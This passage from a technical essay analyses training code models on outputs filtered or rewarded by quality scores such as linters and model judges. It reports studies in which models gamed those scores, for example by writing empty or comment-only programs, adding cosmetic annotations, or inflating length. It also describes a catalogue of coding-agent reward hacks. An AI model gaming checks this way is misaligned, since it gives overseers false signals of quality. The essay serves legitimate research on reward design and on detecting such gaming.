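    return price + surcharge
```

Suppose the express charge rises to 6. The table shows how many places somebody has to edit and the cyclomatic complexity of the most complex function, counting each conditional expression as a branch.

| Version | Highest complexity | Places to edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 2 |
| Original with docstring or suppression comment | 4 | 2 |
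| Split in three | 2 | 2 |
| Simplified | 3 | 1 |

A filter that prefers low complexity per function would rank the split version above the simplified one. The split version is also the easiest to get wrong, because the two copies of the charge are now in different functions.

Any of these edits can improve the code. Splitting a function helps if each part does a separate job, and a suppression comment is the right response to a false alarm. A filter's developer therefore can't prevent cosmetic compliance by banning docstrings, helper functions or comments.

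### What selection on a weak score can deliver

Suppose that a quality score and maintainability both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across a model's passing programs, and that their joint distribution is normal too, with a correlation of r. A program whose score is one standard deviation above average is then, on average, r standard deviations above average in maintainability. If a filter keeps the top fraction p of the programs, their mean score is

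i = φ(z) / p

standard deviations above the mean of all programs. Here z is the cut-off in standard deviations and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point. The mean maintainability of the kept programs is r × i standard deviations above the overall mean.

Animal breeders use the same calculation to predict the gain from breeding only their best animals. Groen Kennisnet's *9.5 Selected proportion and selection intensity* calls i the selection intensity, and its *9.5.1 Appendix* gives i as 1.755 for the top 10% and 2.665 for the top 1%.

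A plausible value for r is 0.25. Scalabrino and colleagues compared 121 metrics with people's understanding of code, and the best had a Kendall's τ of about 0.16. For normally distributed quantities, r = sin(πτ/2), which gives 0.25. That study measured understanding, so the correlation with maintainability as a whole could be higher or lower.

With a correlation of r = 0.25 between score and maintainability, keeping the top 10% of programs by score raises the average score by 1.755 standard deviations and average maintainability by 0.44. The average kept program would be more maintainable than about 67% of the unfiltered ones, but about a third of the kept programs would still be less maintainable than the unfiltered average. Keeping only the top 1% would raise the maintainability gain to 0.67 standard deviations but discard nine tenths of the remaining training data.

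The same formula applies to any other trait that correlates with the score. If a judge's ratings correlate with maintainability at 0.25 and with length at 0.5, keeping the top 10% raises average length by 0.88 standard deviations, twice the gain in maintainability. The trained model will probably learn the extra length more thoroughly than the maintainability, because the selected programs show it more consistently.

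Real scores depart from the bell curve in ways that can reduce the gain. Pylint scores, for example, can't go above 10. If 40% of the passing programs score 10, a filter that keeps a tenth of all programs has to choose at random among those with a 10. Its expected gain is then the same as from keeping the top 40%, about 0.24 standard deviations.

### Why one round is milder than a reward

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a common measure of how much selection has changed the distribution of programs. It is the average, over the selected programs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each one. A divergence of 0 means that selection has not changed the distribution.

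Best-of-n sampling has a simple limit. Many papers had stated that its divergence equals

ln n − (n − 1)/n

but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. It is close to the true value when the model rarely writes the same program twice. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, however many samples the developer draws. Easy exercises, for which a model writes nearly the same function every time, are closer to this case.

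These are the bounds for several values of n, with the average gains for normally distributed scores:

| n | Gain in score | Gain in maintainability at r = 0.25 | Bound on divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.63 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

Best-of-10 gains a little less than keeping the top tenth of a large pool, because the best of ten random samples isn't always in the top tenth.

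One round of best-of-n can make any particular program at most n times as likely. If a model writes a score-raising trick once in a million programs, the trick will appear at most ten times in a million among programs selected by best-of-10. A model fine-tuned on the selected programs may generalise from those examples and use the trick more often than it appears in the training data, but it has few examples to learn from.

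Reinforcement learning has no such cap unless developers add one. The model keeps learning from its latest output, so a one-in-a-million trick can become its usual answer over hundreds of updates.

This difference comes from the total distance the model moves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared the two methods at equal divergence from the starting model, using a large reward model to stand in for true quality. Reinforcement learning was slower than best-of-n both at raising the score and at over-optimising it, which means raising it past the point where true quality starts to fall. A best-of-n filter is mild because n is usually small, but it would no longer be mild if it picked one program in a million.

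### What repeated rounds change

If a model in a self-training loop exactly imitates the programs selected by best-of-10, a second round picks the best of ten programs that were each already the best of ten, which is equivalent to best-of-100. Three rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,000, and the trick from the previous example can then be a thousand times as common as it was at first.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that when a model repeatedly trains on curated samples of its own output, the average reward rises, its variance vanishes, and the model converges on the outputs with the highest reward. The theorem concerns the reward used for curation, so if that reward is a Pylint score, the model ends up writing programs that score 10, and nothing in the process favours the maintainable ones among them.

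Developers can limit the drift by mixing in human-written code, or by restarting each round of fine-tuning from the original model, as Singh and colleagues did. Restarting doesn't remove the drift entirely, because the latest model still generates the training programs.

There is also a limit to how much selection the ratings behind a learned score can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled a score learned from M comparisons between pairs of responses. They proved that the gain in true quality is at most

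σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the divergence and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-10, K is at most 1.40, so the gain can't exceed 1.67 standard deviations even with unlimited ratings.

Once K passes ln(1 + 2pM), stricter selection can't raise this ceiling. More ratings raise it very slowly. To double it, the number of comparisons must be raised to roughly the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. In an experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge and much smaller models as the learned scorers, the predicted relationship fitted the results with an R² between 97% and 99%. The prompts covered mathematics and other topics as well as code, and the ratings weren't about maintainability, but the limit should apply to any classifier trained on a modest number of ratings.

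### How the correlation can fall

So far, r has stayed at 0.25 however strictly the filter selects. There are two reasons to expect it to fall.

Even if nobody games the score, it predicts maintainability less well among programs in the top 10%, because their scores are so similar. Under the normal model, the correlation between score and maintainability drops from 0.25 across all programs to 0.11 among those kept. The score may therefore be nearly useless for ranking the best programs, even if it is good enough for dropping the worst.

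Second, some ways of getting a high score are easier to learn than others. Suppose that 1% of a model's passing programs are cosmetically compliant and always get the top score, while 5% of the others get it by being idiomatic. Then 17% of the top-scoring programs are cosmetic. The developer trains on these, and the new model writes cosmetic programs 17% of the time. Its other programs have also improved, and 20% of them now get the top score. In the second round, half of the top-scoring programs are cosmetic.

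The share of cosmetic programs grows here because a model can reproduce a comment or a docstring template on any task, while a good simplification depends on the task. If the model learned to simplify just as reliably, simplified programs would keep their share. The calculation can't determine how reliably models learn each, so measuring that requires experiments.

### Rewarding clean reports from an analyzer

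*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes REAL, a reinforcement-learning method that scores the programs a model writes during training. The quality reward is 1 if an analyzer finds no problem and 0 otherwise. The functionality reward is the share of unit tests that the program passes. REAL averages the two and gives −1 to programs that don't run.

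In early experiments with the quality reward alone on the PurpleLLaMA security tasks, the model learned to write empty programs or only comments. An empty program has no vulnerabilities, so it gets the maximum score.

Yao and colleagues later compared the rewards on APPS+, a set of programming exercises, using MyPy as the analyzer. MyPy reports missing type annotations and mismatched types in Python code. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which code from Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters passed all tests, had no MyPy findings, or both.

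| Reward | Tests (0.5B) | MyPy (0.5B) | Both (0.5B) | Tests (7B) | MyPy (7B) | Both (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.7 | 21.8 | 5.0 | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
| Tests only | 25.1 | 17.3 | 7.5 | 66.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| Quality only | 4.4 | 99.8 | 4.4 | 56.5 | 94.4 | 54.1 |
| Both | 30.6 | 95.6 | 29.1 | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 |

With the quality reward alone, the smaller model nearly stopped solving tasks, while the larger one lost only 2.5 points. A quality-only reward therefore doesn't always lead to empty code. For a model that already solves most tasks, adding annotations to a working program may be just as easy as writing an empty one.

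The functionality reward prevented the collapse in the smaller model and also raised the larger one's test results. But averaging the two rewards is weaker protection than a test gate. A file of comments that passes no tests could get (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and so could a correct program with one missing annotation. A test gate rejects the file of comments before scoring its quality.

Yao and colleagues call the MyPy score maintainability, but MyPy would accept this function header:

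```python
from typing import Any

def convert(value: Any, scale: Any) -> Any:
```

`Any` makes MyPy accept every type, so annotations that use it satisfy the rule but give a maintainer no information. The pass rates don't distinguish a model that writes `Any` from one that works out the right types. The experiment is good evidence that a correctness term stops the crudest gaming, but it provides little evidence about cosmetic compliance in programs that work.

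It also shows the risk of relying on tests alone. On SafeSQL, a set of database tasks, training the 7B model only to pass tests cut the share of its programs with no detected security flaw from 88% to 6%. With both rewards, the share was 100%. Training with an imperfect second score can therefore be better than training without one.

### A judge that approved code that couldn't run

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) reports a case in which a language model grading code missed much cruder faults than bad style. Being able to read the whole program therefore does not necessarily make such a judge harder to fool than an analyzer.

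Fetanat repeated an earlier evaluation of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and two versions of it trained further with reinforcement learning. One version was rewarded based on test results, and the other based on whether a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the code correct. Each model answered 421 HumanEval and MBPP questions. In the original run, fewer than 1% of each model's answers were empty or invalid Python. In the repeat, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct was as reliable as before, but 63% of the test-trained model's answers and 67% of the judge-trained model's answers were invalid. Nearly all of the judge-trained model's invalid answers had an extra or mismatched closing bracket.

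With 32 attempts per question, the judge accepted at least one of the judge-trained model's answers on 94.0% of the questions, only slightly below the 96.7% in the original run. With 128 attempts, it accepted at least one answer on 96.4% of the questions, but at least one answer passed the tests on only 28.3%. That gap somewhat exaggerates the judge's errors, because the MBPP prompts left out the function names that the tests call. Still, 59% of the answers the judge approved couldn't run.

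Fetanat doesn't claim that this shows a model learning to fool its judge. The test-trained model had the same damage even though its reward never came from a judge. The records are too incomplete to identify the cause, which might be a fault in how the trained models were loaded. The study is evidence about only one judge, from a model family released in 2024.

A developer who kept every answer this judge approved would have trained on mostly invalid code. Python's syntax check catches all of that code without running it, and requiring programs to pass tests also catches many that parse but give wrong answers.

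### Known tricks and the pull towards length

Kadam's review describes gaming of single quality signals that ranges from severe, where reinforcement-learning policies write trivial code, to mild, where fixes satisfy an analyzer but not human reviewers. Kadam's own analyzer loop may be an example of the milder kind, since it cut analyzer findings the most but judges rated its code below the code from best-of-4. Padding a file with clean statements to raise its Pylint score is another example.

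*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) lists 54 kinds of reward hacking by coding agents, including making code look simpler to get under a complexity threshold, flooding it with comments and adding type hints for show. An agent produced the examples on request, so they don't show how often these hacks happen. The test results do suggest that the hacks are hard to detect. The best of the models tested in January 2026 scored 63% at detecting hacks of all kinds when it could compare several runs, and 45% when it saw one at a time. Human reviewers also rejected more of the examples in subjective categories such as complexity gaming.

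Length is a subtler problem because it can arise without anyone intending it. Kadam cites Singhal and others, who found that much of the improvement in reward from training models on human preferences comes from longer responses. Kadam also cites a study which found that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, has a bias that lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. Neither study examined code quality. But a judge that prefers thorough-looking answers could favour the 12-statement solution for summing odd elements over the two-line one, and training on code filtered by that judge would teach the model to write the longer version.

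Comparing only programs of similar length would hide needless code, so a better safeguard is to give the judge pairs of programs that differ only in such code and check that it rates the shorter one higher.

### Better code at the start, the same decline afterwards

An agent that has only learned to make its code look tidy may still make design choices that cause trouble later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that can expose such choices. It has 36 problems divided into 196 stages. An agent writes a program for the first stage of a problem, then keeps extending its own code as the requirements grow. It doesn't know the later requirements in advance and never sees the tests.

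Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. Each function counts in proportion to

complexity × √(lines of code)

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Almost all of the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which rose by 96%, while the density of lines matching the wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%. A filter based on such patterns would therefore have detected almost none of the decline.

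The team then tried a prompt that lists patterns of verbose and over-engineered code to avoid. These are the averages over all stages, along with the percentage of stages for which the agent's program passed all the new tests:

| Model | Erosion without / with prompt | Verbosity without / with prompt | New tests passed without / with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 / 0.42 | 0.46 / 0.31 | 26.0% / 23.5% |
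| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 / 0.28 | 0.33 / 0.24 | 23.5% / 25.5% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 / 0.21 | 0.32 / 0.21 | 28.1% / 24.0% |

The prompt clearly improved both measures. For GPT 5.5, verbosity came close to the average of 0.19 for 473 human-written Python repositories, and erosion fell well below their average of 0.34. But the code generally still got worse from stage to stage, at about the same rate as without the prompt. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved over the course of a run. Orlanski and colleagues conclude that prompting improves initial quality but doesn't stop the decline.

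A lower starting level is worth having even if the decline continues, because the code stays better at every stage. It is less clear whether the code is also easier to extend. If it were, agents should have passed more of the new tests at later stages, but two of the three passed fewer. The differences are four to eight stages out of 196, so they could be due to chance. The prompt may also have distracted the agents from the requirements.

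Cosmetic changes can also improve both measures. A program consisting of one function with a complexity of 12 has an erosion of 1. Splitting that function into two with complexities of 6 and 7 lowers the erosion to 0, whether or not the pieces make sense on their own. The experiment used prompting, not training, and didn't select code by these scores, so it can't show what a filter would do. It does show that a model can improve a lot on static measures without a visible gain in its ability to build on its own code.

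### The case that some gains are real

Much of the evidence for gaming comes from setups that a careful developer would avoid, with one score, no tests and heavy optimization. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for code, advises developers to base rewards on execution where they can and to make preference rewards conditional on correct execution. A filter can apply the same condition by accepting only code that passes tests. This rules out empty programs and leaves only gaming that keeps the program working.

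Several scores can also do better than one. If k scores each correlate with maintainability at r and with each other at ρ, their average correlates with maintainability at

r √k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If four scores each correlate with maintainability at r = 0.25 and are related only through maintainability, the correlation between any two of them, ρ, is r², or 0.06, and their average correlates with maintainability at 0.46. Keeping the top 10% by that average raises maintainability by 0.81 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 for a single score. If the scores correlate with each other at 0.7, about as closely as the ratings of Kadam's two judges, the average reaches only 0.28 and the gain is 0.50. Four linters with similar rules are therefore little better than one. A complexity measure, a duplicate detector and a judge that checks whether names match behaviour should have less in common,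 and a trick that raises one score without improving the code is less likely to raise the others.

Kadam's best-of-n results support this reply, since the programs chosen from four, eight and sixteen samples also did well on measures that the ranker didn't optimise. However, both Gemma models' programs failed more hidden tests as the number of samples grew. With more candidates, the ranker may have picked more programs that were clean because they left out necessary work. The test gate used only the examples in the task description, so a program could pass it and still be wrong, and a stricter gate would be the obvious remedy.

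Consistent style has some value even when a model adopts it only to satisfy a linter. If every function in a project has accurate type annotations, MyPy can report each call that a change has broken. If every name follows one convention, a search for `shipping_rate` won't miss a `ShippingRate` elsewhere. Reviewers also spend less time on formatting. These habits are useful provided the model follows a project's existing conventions where they differ from the linter's rules.

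Cosmetic changes also have drawbacks, though they are usually small. A docstring that restates the signature adds reading and becomes misleading when somebody changes the function without updating the docstring. A suppression comment can hide a real error later. A developer may reasonably accept some of these drawbacks in exchange for fewer real faults, but has to know how many cosmetic changes come with each real fault removed.

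### Tests that separate the two outcomes

All of these tests need the kind of controlled comparison that He and colleagues found rare. A developer should train one model on the filtered programs and another on a random sample of passing programs of the same size and with the same mix of easy and hard tasks. Both models then attempt the same new tasks, and the tests below use only the tasks that both solve.

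The easiest test is to score the code again after a program has deleted all comments and docstrings, replaced identifiers with neutral names such as `v1` and `v2`, and applied one formatter to everything. Suppose filtering raises a judge's average rating from 3.7 to 4.2 on the original code, but only from 3.40 to 3.45 on the stripped code. Then nine tenths of the gain came from names, comments and formatting.

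That wouldn't prove that the gain was cosmetic, because good names and accurate comments help maintainers. The developer could test whether the judge checks accuracy by swapping docstrings between functions and scoring them again. If the ratings don't fall, the judge isn't comparing the docstrings with the code. The developer could also check that the judge still prefers the simplified delivery function to the original after stripping. If it doesn't, stripping has made the judge useless, and a flat result is uninformative.

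Simões and Venson ran part of this test on existing Java code, but none of the filtering studies above stripped and rescored the trained models' code.

The second test is to evaluate with a tool that was not used for selection, as Kadam did with the two fine-tuned Gemma models. This test is most convincing when the tool's score is hard to improve through surface changes, as with a duplicate detector.

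The most direct test is to give a person or an agent the same change request for each model's solution, without revealing which model wrote it. The developer records whether the change works, whether it breaks anything that worked before and how long it takes. For the delivery function, the request could be to raise the express charge. An agent could fail on the split version by updating only one of the two copies, whereas the simplified version has only one copy to update.

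Neither Patel and colleagues nor Orlanski and colleagues compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered code in this way. Such a comparison would need many tasks. If changes succeed 55% of the time on one model's code and 60% on the other's, detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 1,500 attempts on each. Using agents makes that many attempts practical. A smaller trial with people would still be necessary, since agents may cope easily with long functions and poor names that slow people down.
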